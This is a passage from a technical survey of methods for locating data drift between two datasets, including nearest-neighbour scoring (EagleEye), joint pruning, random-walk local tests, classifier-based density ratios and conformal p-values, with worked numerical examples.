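*Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) defines a category in categorical data as drifted if its share of the total drift exceeds a tolerance γ. In a simulation with five categories, two of which had drifted, this rule marked exactly those two in 61 per cent of runs with 500 points per sample and 98 per cent with 5,000, although the global test already rejected decisively at 500. These figures need some caution, because with γ = 0.40 at most two categories can exceed the limit if the shares add up to one, yet the average number marked at 500 points was 2.4.

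If both datasets cover the same length of time, the analyst can also avoid the problem by comparing counts instead of shares. Both samples in the worked example have 50,000 background points, so the counts agree everywhere except in the region that gained 250 points.

### Displaced points

Springer and Laio included a different kind of shift in their benchmark. They moved one of the four background components, which holds 30 per cent of the 50,000 points, without adding anything.

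Suppose such a component has a normal distribution and all 15,000 of its points move to the right by 0.2 standard deviations in one feature. The old and new bell curves cross halfway between their centres. About 8,100 of the component's points in the comparison sample lie to the right of the crossing, compared with about 6,900 in the reference sample. The comparison sample therefore has an excess of only about 1,200 points there, and a deficit of the same size to the left.

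A displacement always produces both an over-density and an under-density, because each distribution's total probability is 1. The deficit is spread thinly over the whole background when a new population arrives, as in the 0.995 above, but is right beside the excess when a component moves. Springer and Laio designed their procedure for the second case. It removes excess points from both datasets together, because removing points from one changes the neighbourhoods of the other.

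The excess grows as the component moves further. It is about 600 points for a displacement of 0.1 standard deviations, 3,000 for 0.5, 5,700 for 1 and 14,300 for 4. In Springer and Laio's experiments, the share of samples that their method extracted rose steadily with the displacement, even though the same 30 per cent of the data moved every time.

A better method could not recover the other 13,800 points, because moving all 15,000 by 0.2 standard deviations gives the same distribution as deleting 1,200 points from the left side and adding 1,200 on the right. An analyst can tell these two changes apart only if individual items can be followed, for example because the same patients were measured twice.

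The new-population definition describes this shift badly. Under that definition, Q = (1 − ε)P + εS, so the comparison density can never fall below (1 − ε) times the reference density. If the component lies well away from the others, the density two standard deviations to the left of its old centre falls to 66 per cent of its former value. ε must then be at least 34 per cent, even though only 2.4 per cent of the probability has moved.

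Hinder and colleagues faced the same question in the experiments for their survey, where a uniform square of data moves along its diagonal. Every point moves, but they count only the points outside the overlap of the old and new squares as drifting. If a unit square moves by 0.05 in each direction, these points make up just under 10 per cent of each dataset. The density ratio is exactly 1 in the overlap, so the drifting points are clearly defined. Normal distributions give no such clear division, because their tails extend over the whole space and the ratio differs from 1 almost everywhere. The survey's formal treatment therefore replaces the distributions with a grid of uniform cells. This captures movement between cells but not within them, so the cell size affects which points count as drifting.

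### Under-densities

Where comparison points are missing, the comparison sample has few or no points to flag, so the evidence is in the reference sample. *Detecting Localized Density Anomalies in Multivariate Data via Coin-Flip Statistics* (Springer, Scaffidi and colleagues, 2025) presents EagleEye, a nearest-neighbour method that looks for over-densities in the comparison sample. It then swaps the two datasets and repeats the search, because an over-density of reference points is an under-density of comparison points.

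One test of EagleEye used a comparison set of 50,000 points spread evenly through a cube. Each point inside a small sphere at the centre was then moved, with 90 per cent probability, to a random place in the cube. The sphere would normally hold about 210 points, so about 190 moved. No method could find these 190, because they now look like any other background point and raise the density elsewhere by only 0.4 per cent. EagleEye instead flagged reference points in the sphere, where the moved points had left a gap.

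The team also applied EagleEye to daily temperature maps of the Northern Hemisphere. After removing the warming trend and the seasonal cycle, they compared 1951–1974 with later periods of the same length. In summer, most of the flagged days came from the early period, so some temperature patterns had become rarer. In winter, most came from the later periods, so some patterns had become more common. Because gains and losses must balance in each season, other patterns must have replaced the lost summer ones, but these were presumably too varied to form a detectable over-density.

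### New and old points in the same place

When a new population overlaps the old one, the data determine what share of the points at x is new. If the mixture model holds, the share is

εs(x) / q(x) = 1 − (1 − ε)/r(x)

where s is the density of the new population. In the worked example, the small region holds 350 comparison points, and the formula gives 71 per cent, or 250 of them. If new and old points are distributed in the same way within the region, each of the 350 has a 71 per cent probability of being new. Flagging all of them produces 100 errors, and no ranking of the points can do better than chance. More data would make the 71 per cent more precise without revealing which points are new. Another feature might, if the two populations differ in it.

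EagleEye made two kinds of error on simulated clusters. The largest cluster consisted of 900 points added to a uniform background. The first step flagged 1,320 points, including 897 of the added ones. Many of the other 423 lay just outside the cluster and were flagged because their neighbourhoods reached into it. Later steps trimmed these outer points, leaving 1,072 points, of which 861 were added. Most of the other 211 are probably background points that lie among the added ones, where trimming cannot separate them.

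The shifted share is also the smallest share of new items that could explain the difference. An excess of 250 points could come from 250 new items that all fall in the region, or from 500 new items, half of which look exactly like ordinary ones. Both cases give the same comparison distribution. A new population need not form a compact region. Grosso and colleagues tested rare signals whose effect was spread smoothly over the tail or the whole range of the data.

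The problem disappears if the populations do not overlap. In an image benchmark from *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions*, the shifted images show a fish, the tench, facing one way before the change and the other way after it. All other images come from unchanged classes. A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers, and in this form straight boundaries separate the three groups, so each image either belongs to the shift or does not. Even so, no method beat random guessing until there were 250 images from each period, with 98 shifted in total.

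### Outliers

An outlier lies where data are scarce. *Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data*, a 2023 comparison of detection methods, distinguishes global anomalies, which lie in regions of low density, from local ones, where the density is low only relative to nearby normal regions. Neither definition involves a second dataset. If one item in a thousand has an odd weight in both datasets, these outliers have a density ratio of 1 and don't indicate a shift.

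A shift can also occur where data are plentiful. In the worked example, each of the 250 new points could be an ordinary reading, and the shift would still show because there are too many such points. *Algorithmic Frameworks for the Detection of High Density Anomalies* (2020) covers unusual cases inside dense regions and treats high and low density as a matter of degree.

EagleEye does not detect single outliers, because the nearest neighbours of one stray point are mostly background points from both datasets, in the usual proportions. At the strict threshold used in the cluster experiment, with equal sample sizes, a point needed at least 21 comparison points among its neighbours to be flagged. A cluster of ten new points far from everything else would therefore not be flagged, though an outlier detector might catch all ten.

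### What a localisation method can return

Individual samples can be accurately listed as shifted only when the two populations do not overlap. When they do overlap, the flagged points mark out a region, and we also need to know whether that region has gained or lost points relative to the reference sample. *Model based Explanations of Concept Drift* makes this distinction by dividing the drift locus into parts that are more likely before the change and parts that are more likely after it.

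A method can also give each point a score, which may measure the size of the change or the strength of the evidence for it. Hinder and colleagues' survey describes informativity, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how much a point's position helps in predicting its dataset. If r(x) = 1.1 over a wide area and the samples are the same size, informativity stays below 0.01 no matter how much data there is. EagleEye's score comes from a p-value and grows with the data. At the same ratio, the count among 40,000 neighbours would be more than 9 standard deviations from the count expected by chance.

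Scores based on p-values also produce false flags. With 50,000 unchanged points, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, a method flags about 2,500 by chance. EagleEye's default rate of one in 100,000 reduces this to about 0.5. A point without a flag may still lie in a shifted region. Springer and Laio similarly warn that the subsets left after their method removes the excess have no detectable difference but may still have different distributions.

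The most informative figure for a region is the share of its comparison points that are in excess. If the excess comes from a new population, this share is the region's purity. EagleEye estimates purity without labels by moving reference points into the comparison sample one at a time and counting how many it flags. In the worked example, an estimated 71 per cent of the region's comparison points are in excess, with a standard error of 3 percentage points.

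## Finding shifted regions from nearest neighbours

A global nearest-neighbour test counts same-sample neighbours around every point and then adds up the counts, which discards most of the local information. The small region in the worked example therefore barely changes the total.

Adding up the counts can also make opposite signals cancel. ASK-NN, the variant by Zakharov and colleagues, adds up the counts of the reference points only. With n reference points, m comparison points and N = n + m, the expected total under shuffled labels is

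k n(n − 1) / (N − 1)

One experiment used 250 reference points from a normal distribution and 250 comparison points from a wider one with the same mean, with up to 2,500 features. Henze's count lost almost all its power, while ASK-NN did best of the five tests.

This happens because of how distances behave when there are many features. Suppose there are 1,000 features, and the comparison distribution has a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1. The average squared distance is 2,000 between two reference points, 3,250 between a reference point and a comparison point, and 4,500 between two comparison points. Nearly every point's nearest neighbour is therefore a reference point. All 250 reference points have a nearest neighbour from their own sample and none of the comparison points does, so the total is 250 out of 500, almost exactly what chance would give. ASK-NN also counts 250, but its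 count would be only about 125 by chance, so it rejects easily. If the reference sample were the wider one, ASK-NN's count would be close to zero, and it would miss the shift because it rejects only when the count is high.

ASK-NN still returns one number for each pair of datasets. When Zakharov and colleagues compared a language model's hidden states on a prompt with those on its response, they got one score for the whole response. For LLaMA-2-7B on a set of conversational questions, this score ranked a made-up response above a faithful one 78 per cent of the time, but it does not show which words in the response are at fault.

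### Scoring each point with coin tosses

EagleEye, the method of Springer and colleagues, gives each point its own test. Take a comparison point and list its nearest neighbours in the pooled data, starting with the closest. Write 1 for a neighbour from the comparison sample and 0 for one from the reference sample. If the two distributions are the same around this point, the sequence of ones and zeros behaves like a series of coin tosses in which the probability of a 1 is

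p̂ = m / (n + m)

Let B(K) be the number of ones among the first K neighbours. The score at size K is

Υ(K) = −ln Pr[Binomial(K, p̂) ≥ B(K)]

The score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of getting at least that many ones by chance. For example, with equal sample sizes, 8 ones among the first 10 neighbours have a tail probability of 56/1024, or 0.055, and a score of 2.9.

An analyst does not know in advance how large a shifted region is, so EagleEye computes the score at every neighbourhood size from 1 to a maximum K_M and keeps the highest score. Small neighbourhoods suit a compact cluster in an almost empty area, while a slight excess over a wide area becomes significant only with many neighbours.

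When nothing has changed, a score at a single size reaches 11.5 with a probability of one in 100,000, but the largest of 500 scores exceeds 11.5 more often. EagleEye therefore sets the threshold by simulation. It generates many random sequences of K_M coin tosses, computes the largest score for each, and picks the value that only one sequence in 100,000 reaches. With K_M = 500 and equal sample sizes, the threshold is 14.04. At a single size, the probability of reaching it is about one in 1.25 million, so searching 500 sizes makes this about 12 times as likely. The increase is far less than 500-fold because the counts at neighbouring sizes are almost the same.

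If a point's 20 nearest neighbours are all comparison points, which has a probability of 1/2²⁰, its score is 20 ln 2 = 13.86, below the threshold. If the nearest 21 are, the score is 14.56 and EagleEye flags the point. Larger neighbourhoods can reach the threshold with a more even mix. Among 100 neighbours, 75 must be comparison points, which corresponds to a density ratio of 3. Among 500, about 304 are enough, a ratio of about 1.55. At the centre of the region in the worked example, 350 of the nearest 450 neighbours are comparison points, and the score is about 76.

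These figures change a lot when the samples differ in size. If the comparison sample is a tenth of the pooled data, each comparison neighbour in a row adds 2.3 to the score, so about six or seven are enough. To find a gap in the comparison sample, EagleEye swaps the two datasets and looks for too many reference neighbours. Each of those adds only 0.105, so reaching 14.04 would take more than 130 in a row. With a small comparison sample, EagleEye can therefore detect a new cluster quite easily but can seldom detect a gap.

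The threshold is approximate for two reasons. The neighbours are drawn without replacement from a finite pool, so the exact distribution of B(K) is hypergeometric, which is slightly narrower than the binomial. Springer and colleagues limit K_M to 5 per cent of the data to keep the difference small. The threshold is also estimated by simulation, and the estimate depends on the few most extreme sequences. For daily temperature maps they used K_M = 100 and a threshold of 11.7, which looks too low for a rate of one in 100,000. A run of 17 comparison neighbours exceeds this threshold and has a probability of 7.6 in a million. Sequences with a single reference point among the first 17 neighbours and none in the next five add another 4 in a million, which already brings the total above the intended rate. With 2,130 days in each period, though, even a rate several times too high would produce less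 than one false flag on average.

### Innocent points around a real anomaly

A point can get a high score even if nothing has changed at its own position. Suppose a comparison point lies a little way outside a shifted region. Its 100 nearest neighbours are ordinary background, 50 from each sample. The next 200 neighbours reach into the region, and 150 of them are comparison points. In total, 200 of the 300 neighbours are comparison points, which gives a score of about 19, well above the threshold. Background points around shifted regions therefore get flagged too.

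The halo widens as K_M increases, because larger neighbourhoods reach the region from farther away. In one simulation, Springer and colleagues added a cluster of 300 points to a uniform background. The first step flagged 436 points with K_M = 300, 507 with K_M = 500, and 568 with K_M = 700, including all 300 added points each time.

EagleEye removes most of the halo by pruning. It deletes the highest-scoring point from the comparison sample, together with its nearest neighbours up to the first reference point. It then recomputes the scores and repeats until none reaches the threshold. Deletion starts at the centre of the region, where the scores are highest. As the excess there shrinks, the neighbourhoods of the halo points return to an even mix and their scores fall below the threshold, so most of them are never deleted.

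For the 300-point cluster, with K_M = 500, pruning deleted 230 points, 214 of them added points. It deleted fewer than 300 because it stops once the remaining excess is no longer significant, before the excess reaches zero. With samples of equal size, a neighbourhood of 300 comparison points and 200 reference points still has a score below 14.04.

The deleted points show roughly how large the excess is, but they don't include every point in the region. A third step, which Springer and colleagues call repêchage, recovers the others. It first clusters the originally flagged points so that separate anomalies are treated separately. In each cluster, the cutoff is the first percentile of the deleted points' original scores, and every flagged point with an original score at or above it joins the final set. Most halo points fall below the cutoff because their nearest neighbours are balanced, which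 lowers their scores. For the cluster of 300 added points, the final set had 308 points, 281 of them added.

### Estimating purity by moving reference points

The final set still contains background points from the comparison sample that happen to lie inside the region. EagleEye estimates their number using reference points, which come from the same background distribution. It moves each reference point in turn into the comparison sample, computes its score there, and moves it back. The estimate is the number of reference points whose scores reach the cluster's cutoff, here called the injected count.

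The two samples may contain different amounts of background, so the injected count needs rescaling. The estimate is

purity = [A − I × (m − D_comp) / (n − D_ref)] / A

where A is the size of the final set, I is the injected count, and D_comp and D_ref are the numbers of points that pruning deleted from the comparison and reference samples. For the 300-point cluster, A = 308 and I = 25. Across the whole simulation, which had several clusters in each dataset, pruning deleted 2,058 of the 50,000 comparison points and 1,086 of the 50,000 reference points. The scaling factor is 47,942/48,914, or 0.98, so the expected background is 24.5 points and the estimated purity is 283.5/308, or 0.92. The true figure is 281/308, or 0.91. A count of 25 has a standard deviation of about 5, which gives the estimate an uncertainty of roughly 0.016.

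The purity estimate also offers some protection against a badly drawn region. In the same simulation, a cluster of 50 added points gave a final set of 62 at the default settings. When Springer and colleagues raised the per-point false-alarm rate to five in 100,000, the set grew to 92. Both sets contained all 50 added points. The cutoff is unstable for such a small cluster because it depends on one or two low-scoring points. But the injected count also rose, from 11 to 50, which lowered the estimated purity from 0.83 to about 0.47. The true purity fell from 0.81 to 0.54, so the estimate correctly indicated that about half of the second set was background.

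The purity estimate is less reliable for a faint signal in a dense background. In simulated particle collisions with a 0.3 per cent signal, one of the two regions that EagleEye found had an estimated purity of 0.07 and a true purity of 0.41.

### Pruning both datasets together

EagleEye handles over-densities and under-densities in two separate passes, each starting from the full data. This works well when the two kinds of region are far apart, but not when a component is displaced, because the regions then lie side by side and deleting points from one dataset changes the scores in the other.

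Springer and Laio prune both datasets in the same loop, and a round can remove points from either or both. Their procedure simulates coin tosses to get the distribution of scores with no shift, once for each direction, and takes the 97th percentile of each. With 50,000 unchanged points, about 1,500 scores would lie above the percentile. A one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then compares the observed scores above it with the simulated ones. If the observed scores are significantly more extreme, the procedure deletes the highest-scoring point or points from that dataset, along with their neighbours up to the first point of the other dataset.

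Recomputing every score after every deletion would be slow, so the procedure updates only the scores in the two tails until neither test rejects. It then recomputes all the scores on the remaining data, because other points may have entered the tails in the meantime. If either test now rejects, pruning resumes; otherwise it ends.

This stopping rule differs from EagleEye's, which continues until no single score is above the threshold. A test on the whole tail can detect many moderately high scores that would not be significant individually, a pattern that a displaced component produces. But passing the test does not prove that the remaining samples are equal, because the test may lack the power to detect the remaining differences. It also assesses only scores from neighbourhoods of up to K_M points, in the features that the analyst chose to measure. As the pseudocode describes it, the test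 compares only scores above the 97th percentile, so it could miss a residual shift that puts more points into the tail without making the tail longer.

Pruning may leave samples that are more comparable than the originals, but it doesn't necessarily improve a model that uses them. Springer and Laio pruned two sets of heart recordings from healthy people and compared classifiers for five heart conditions, trained and tested before and after pruning. The results improved for some conditions and worsened for the rest.

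### Testing neighbourhoods with a random walk

Landa, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Local Two-Sample Testing over Graphs and Point-Clouds by Random-Walk Distributions*, explain why a significance level for a single point is hard to interpret. Each point has only one random label, "reference" or "comparison". If the density ratio at its exact position is 1, the label is "comparison" with probability p, the overall share of comparison points, whatever the labels of the points around it. The surrounding labels are evidence about this point only if the densities change smoothly, which the analyst has to assume.

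A flag from EagleEye therefore describes a neighbourhood and, as the halo shows, may not hold for the point at its centre. Landa and colleagues make the neighbourhood explicit by assigning the pooled points non-negative weights w₁, w₂, … that add up to 1. They then test whether the weighted average of the comparison density minus the reference density is positive. If it is, the comparison density must exceed the reference density at one or more of the points with positive weight, but the test does not identify which.

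The weights come from a random walk on a graph that connects similar points, with stronger links between more similar ones. Rescaling the links gives the probabilities of moving from each point to the others. The walk starts at one point and takes t steps, and the weight of every other point is the probability that the walk ends there. The weights are concentrated around the starting point when t is small and spread out as t grows, so t has the same role as the neighbourhood size K in EagleEye.

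The test statistic is

S = Σ wⱼ (zⱼ − p) / √(Σ wⱼ²)

where zⱼ is 1 for a comparison point and 0 for a reference point. If the weights are equal over a group of M points, S is √M times the difference between the group's share of comparison points and p. For one neighbourhood chosen in advance, the test rejects at level α if S exceeds √(0.5 ln(1/α)). For a search over T combinations of starting point and number of steps, α/T replaces α, which is the Bonferroni correction again.

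Suppose there are 100,000 points in total, half from each sample, and the search uses 20 walk lengths per point. Then T is 2 million, and at α = 0.05 the threshold is 2.96. For the region in the worked example, with equal weights on its 450 points, S is √450 × (0.778 − 0.5) = 5.89, so the test rejects. The amount by which S exceeds the threshold also gives a lower bound on the size of the shift, here (5.89 − 2.96)/√450 = 0.14. The expected share of comparison points in the region is therefore at least 64 per cent, compared with an observed share of 78 per cent.

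The random-walk test is stricter than EagleEye at its default setting. With the same 2 million combinations and equal weights, it requires 36 comparison neighbours in a row (EagleEye requires 21), 80 out of 100 (75), or 317 out of 500 (304). These stricter thresholds limit the probability of any false rejection in the whole dataset to 5 per cent. The guarantee holds for finite samples and requires only that the labels are independent given the positions of the points.

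The number of walk lengths has little effect on the threshold. Landa and colleagues prove that a limited set of lengths is enough to approximate all of them, whatever the graph. For 100,000 points, their bound allows at most several hundred billion combinations, which would raise the threshold only to about 3.9, because it grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number. They also prove that no test that works for every such graph can detect shifts that shrink at a faster rate as the data grow. The threshold's constants can still be loose when one sample is much smaller than the other, because they come from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any share p.

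A graph can also follow the shape of the data. One of Landa and colleagues' examples is a rolled-up sheet in which different stretches contain more points from one sample or the other. Two layers of the roll can be close together in space but far apart along the sheet, so a ball that grows around a point soon reaches the next layer and mixes the two populations. A random walk on the graph stays on the sheet, unless the analyst connects each point to so many neighbours that some links jump between layers. The published algorithm computes a full eigenvalue decomposition of the graph, which generally takes time proportional to the cube of the number of points. This is practical for the example's 2,400 points but not for 100,000.

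### Many tests on overlapping neighbourhoods

EagleEye's threshold accounts for the search over neighbourhood sizes but not for the number of points. At the default rate, 0.5 false flags are expected among 50,000 unchanged points, and swapping the datasets to look for gaps doubles that number. If the scores were independent, the probability of at least one false flag in a single direction would be 39 per cent. Bringing it below 5 per cent with a Bonferroni correction would require a rate of one in a million per point. This stricter rate would make little difference to detecting a strong shift like the one in the worked example, where the scores are around 76.

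The scores are not independent, since two adjacent points share most of their 500 nearest neighbours. The expected number of false flags is still 0.5, because expected counts add up whether or not the scores are independent. But the false flags are clustered, so most unchanged datasets will have none and a few will have many from the same chance fluctuation. Ten adjacent flagged points are therefore closer to one finding than to ten. The Bonferroni correction is valid under any dependence between the tests, but the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test in Springer and Laio's stopping rule assumes independent scores. With overlapping neighbourhoods, it probably rejects too often and deletes too much.

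A popular alternative to limiting the number of false flags is to limit the false discovery rate, which is their share among all flags. This is of limited use for localisation with nearest neighbours, because halo points are background points but do not count as false discoveries. Their neighbourhoods really do contain too many comparison points. A method could therefore keep the false discovery rate at 5 per cent and still return a list that is one third background.

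Dependence between the rows of the data is more serious because it affects the coin tosses themselves. Consecutive days have similar weather. If a pattern lasts for 18 days in one of the later periods, each day's 17 nearest neighbours may be the other days in that spell. A run of 17 is enough to flag a day at the threshold Springer and colleagues used for the temperature maps, so one long spell could look like a change in the climate. They checked their results by moving the start of the reference period by up to a year and found almost no difference. But this keeps most of the same days, so it would not reveal the problem. The random-walk test has the same weakness because its guarantee needs independent labels.

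Zakharov and colleagues found that a formula for the null distribution can be unreliable on real data even when the rows are separate documents. They compared scientific abstracts written by people with abstracts written by GPT-4, using a neural network to convert each text into a list of numbers. With the threshold from large-sample theory, ASK-NN's false-alarm rate could deviate from 5 per cent. Setting the threshold by shuffling the labels kept the rate close to 5 per cent with little loss of power. An analyst can calibrate EagleEye similarly, by shuffling the labels of the real data and recomputing every score, which preserves the actual overlaps between neighbourhoods. If rows are dependent, the analyst should shuffle whole blocks, such as months or documents.

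None of these corrections covers choices that the analyst makes after seeing results. In the collider data, Springer and colleagues chose the threshold that roughly maximised the estimated purity. Trying ten settings and reporting the best one raises the chance of a false finding above the nominal rate.

### Distance, scaling and many features

All of these methods depend on which points count as close. Suppose one feature is a weight in kilograms, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and another is a temperature in degrees, with a standard deviation of 5. Euclidean distance then depends almost entirely on temperature. If the new population were 0.02 kilograms heavier, a shift of two standard deviations, its points would still be mixed evenly with the old ones in every neighbourhood. Measuring weight in milligrams would instead make temperature irrelevant.

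Springer and Laio avoid this by rescaling every feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before they compute distances. This removes the effect of units but gives features that contain only noise as much weight as the others. Knowledge of the subject can help in choosing better features. Springer and colleagues first described each particle collision with 14 numbers, including the three momentum components of each of two jets of particles. Two jets with the same total momentum can point in different directions, so using the components can place similar collisions far apart. Replacing the components with the total, and some other measurements with their ratios, left eight features and made EagleEye more sensitive. They could check this because the collisions were simulated and they knew which ones were the signal, but an analyst with unlabelled data can't check the choice of features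 this way.

With many features, the mix of nearby points can stop reflecting the density ratio. In the example with 1,000 features and a wider comparison distribution, the comparison density at a typical comparison point is about 10⁹⁵ times the reference density. Yet that point's nearest neighbours are all reference points, because with a few hundred points in 1,000 dimensions even the nearest neighbour is far away. EagleEye would flag the reference points as an over-density and none of the comparison points, so it would detect that the datasets differ but locate only half of the difference. The problem is milder in real data, which often vary in far fewer directions than they have features. Springer and colleagues recommend larger values of K_M when there are many features.

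Larger neighbourhoods do not help if the shift affects only a few features and the others mask it. Springer and Laio acknowledge that their procedure then fails, because it uses flagged points to find the relevant features, and no points are flagged if all the scores in the full feature space are ordinary. In such cases, they suggest that an analyst who already suspects a group of samples, perhaps because they came from a particular machine, could search for a subset of features in which that group stands out, and drop the suspicion if there is none.

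## Finding shifted samples with a trained classifier

Nearest-neighbour methods depend on the distance the analyst has chosen, so seventeen irrelevant features can hide a shift in three relevant ones. A classifier trained to tell the two datasets apart can learn which features separate them and ignore the rest. The classifier two-sample test uses only the classifier's accuracy, but most classifiers also give each point a probability of coming from the comparison sample, which an analyst can convert into an estimate of the density ratio.

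### From a probability to a density ratio

Pool n reference points with density p(x) and m comparison points with density q(x). Near a position x, the expected number of reference points is proportional to n p(x) and the expected number of comparison points to m q(x). The probability that a point at x comes from the comparison sample is therefore

π(x) = m q(x) / [n p(x) + m q(x)]

The probability that it comes from the reference sample, 1 − π(x), has the same denominator, which cancels when we divide one by the other:

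π(x) / [1 − π(x)] = (m/n) × r(x)

The left side is the posterior odds that a point belongs to the comparison sample, given its position. They equal the density ratio r(x) times the ratio of the sample sizes, m/n, so multiplying them by n/m gives r(x).

The small region in the worked example holds 350 comparison points and 100 reference points. A perfect classifier would output 350/450, or 0.778, for every point there. The odds are 3.5, and multiplying by 50,000/50,250 gives a density ratio of 3.48.

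Now suppose the reference sample were ten times as large, with 500,000 points. The region would hold about 1,000 reference points, and the classifier's output there would fall to 350/1,350, or 0.26. The odds would be 0.35, and multiplying by 500,000/50,250 gives 3.48 again. But the most accurate prediction would now be "reference" everywhere, including inside the region, so the shift could be detected from the classifier's probabilities but not from its accuracy.

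Converting the classifier's output to a density ratio is unstable when the output is near 1. When the two samples are the same size, an output of 0.99 means a ratio of 99 and an output of 0.999 means a ratio of 999, yet few classifiers are reliable to the third decimal place. *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* (Kim, Lee and Lei, 2018) therefore compares π(x) with the overall share of comparison points instead of using the ratio. This difference is always finite, and it is zero exactly where the density ratio is 1.

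### Why a small region barely affects training

Most training procedures minimise a loss averaged over all points. With the common log loss, each point's loss is −ln of the probability that the classifier gave to its true label. In the worked example, a classifier that outputs one half for every point has an average loss of ln 2, or 0.693, and a total loss of about 69,500 over all 100,250 points. A second classifier that differs only inside the region, where it correctly outputs 0.778, has an average loss of 0.530 on the 450 points there. Its total loss is lower by about 74, or only 0.1 per cent, even though it fits the region perfectly.

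Fitting noise can lower the training loss by more than fitting the region does. In large samples, a free parameter with nothing real to fit still lowers the total training loss by about 0.5 on average, so 150 of them lower it by as much as fitting the region does. A network with 20 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units has about 5,600 parameters. Fitting noise raises the loss on new data, which is why people who train networks penalise large weights or stop training early. Both precautions also make it harder for the network to fit the region, which may be why one neural-network baseline missed a cluster that the experimenters had injected.

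The same holds if we measure error as the squared difference between the estimated and true probabilities. A classifier that ignores the region is wrong by 0.278 inside it but almost exactly right elsewhere, so its root-mean-square error over the whole dataset is still less than 0.02.

### A regression test at a single point

Kim and colleagues turn the estimated probability into a test at any chosen point. The null hypothesis at x is that π(x) equals the overall share of comparison points, m/N, where N = n + m. The analyst fits a regression model that predicts the label (0 for reference, 1 for comparison) from the features, and computes

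T(x) = [π̂(x) − m/N]²

where π̂(x) is the model's estimate. The analyst then shuffles the labels, refits the model and recomputes T(x), and does this many times. The p-value at x is the share of shuffles that give a larger T(x), with 1 added to the numerator and the denominator. If there are many test points, a multiple-testing correction follows.

Any regression model can be used to estimate π̂. With the 100 nearest neighbours of a point at the centre of the region, π̂ would be about 0.78. Under shuffled labels the estimate has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so 0.78 is about 5.5 standard deviations away and the p-value is about 3 in 100 million. This is below the 5 in 10 million required by a Bonferroni correction for all 100,250 points. Reaching that threshold by shuffling would take two million refits. Kim and colleagues avoid these refits for nearest-neighbour and kernel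 regression by proving that the shuffled statistic, suitably scaled, approaches a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom as the data grow. They give no such result for random forests.

They also prove that the power of the test at x depends on the regression's mean squared error at x. The average error over all points determines the power of the global version, but a small average error doesn't guarantee power inside a small region. If we assume only that π(x) changes at a limited rate from place to place, the smallest squared deviation that any test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to N^(−2/(2+d)), where d is the number of features. Halving it takes four times as much data with two features and about 2,000 times as much with twenty. If the data lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than there are features, d becomes the dimension of the surface. In one of their simulations,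 each data point was a 16 × 16 image of a straight edge, so two numbers, the edge's angle and position, determined all 256 pixels. With 100 images per sample, the test found most of the places where the samples differed.

In their main application, the team compared galaxies that form many stars with galaxies that form few, using seven measurements of each galaxy's shape. Some measurements have extreme outliers or mix discrete and continuous values, so distances between galaxies would mean little. The team therefore used a random forest, which depends only on the order of values within each feature. They fitted it on 684 galaxies and ran the test at the positions of another 684. Galaxies with little star formation dominated the regions of concentrated, undisturbed shapes, in agreement with earlier astronomy. The difference between the two groups is large and widespread, so the example does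 not test whether the method can find a rare shift.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their false-alarm guarantee holds only when the two distributions agree everywhere, which is the case that shuffling the labels simulates. If the distributions agree at x but differ nearby, a regression that averages over a wide neighbourhood can pick up the nearby difference. EagleEye has the same halo problem but includes a pruning step to deal with it.

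### Model-based drift localisation

In 2022 Hinder and colleagues proposed model-based drift localisation, a general method that trains a classifier to predict whether a point arrived before or after a change. It scores each point by its informativity, which measures from 0 to 1 how much the point's position helps in that prediction. A permutation test then converts the scores into p-values. For nearest neighbours, decision trees and random forests, the null distribution can be calculated from a formula, so no shuffling is needed.

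Older methods form their groups without using the period labels. A kdq-tree cuts the range of each feature in half, then halves the pieces, and so on. LDD-DIS compares the numbers of neighbours from the two periods around each point. A decision tree trained on the labels can instead place its cuts where the two periods differ. But the tree will find some differences even if the labels are random. If we tested its groups on the training data, we would report many shifts that are not there, so we have to test them on points that were not used to learn them.

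Suppose we have 500 images, grow a tree on 250 of them, and test its ten groups on the other 250, about 25 per group. After a Bonferroni correction for ten groups, a group is significant only if at least 20 of its 25 images come from the same period. If we grow the tree on 400 images instead, the groups may be better, but only about ten test images remain for each, and all ten must come from the same period for the group to be significant. Growing the tree on fewer images leaves more for testing, but the groups may be worse.

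The survey by Hinder and colleagues compares these methods on the moving square, in which a uniform square of data slides along its diagonal. They measured performance by the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen shifted point gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unshifted one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing 0.5. The kdq-tree was only slightly better than guessing, and LDD-DIS rarely reached 0.6. Model-based localisation with a random forest did best, but its performance fell sharply when they rotated the data so that the shift involved combinations of features. Trees split on one feature at a time, so they need many splits to follow a slanted boundary. Adding pure noise features made all the methods worse. The forest coped moderately well on unrotated data, because training on the labels allowed it to ignore the noise.

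The classifier performs better on images if a pretrained network first converts them into numerical features. *Conceptualizing Concept Drift* (Roberts, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) did this for streams of 500 images of food or of wolves and foxes, with each class randomly assigned to appear only before the change, only after it, or throughout. A random forest then predicted whether each image came from before or after the change with about 80 per cent accuracy. This is close to the maximum, which is about 83 per cent if a third of the images belong to classes that appear throughout, because no classifier can date those images with better than 50 per cent accuracy.

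### Conformal p-values

In 2026 Hinder and colleagues proposed a way to avoid the trade-off between learning groups and testing them. It uses conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible classes for each point instead of a single class. The set contains the true class with a probability the analyst chooses in advance. If the set for an image contains "after" but not "before", the method treats the image as shifted because it would be out of place in the earlier period.

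The algorithm repeats the following steps many times, 100 in the main experiments.

1. Draw a bootstrap sample, which means drawing as many images as the dataset has, with replacement. About 37 per cent of the images never come up. These are the out-of-bag images.
2. Train a classifier on the images that did come up.
3. For each out-of-bag image and each period, compute a p-value by comparing the image with the other out-of-bag images from that period.
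4. Keep the smaller of the two p-values.

Each image's final p-value is the median of its p-values from the rounds in which it was out of bag, about 37 of the 100.

The formula in step 3 is

p_c = (1 + number of calibration images with a score at or below this image's) / (1 + number of calibration images)

where c is one of the two periods, the score is the classifier's probability for period c, and the calibration images are the other out-of-bag images from that period.

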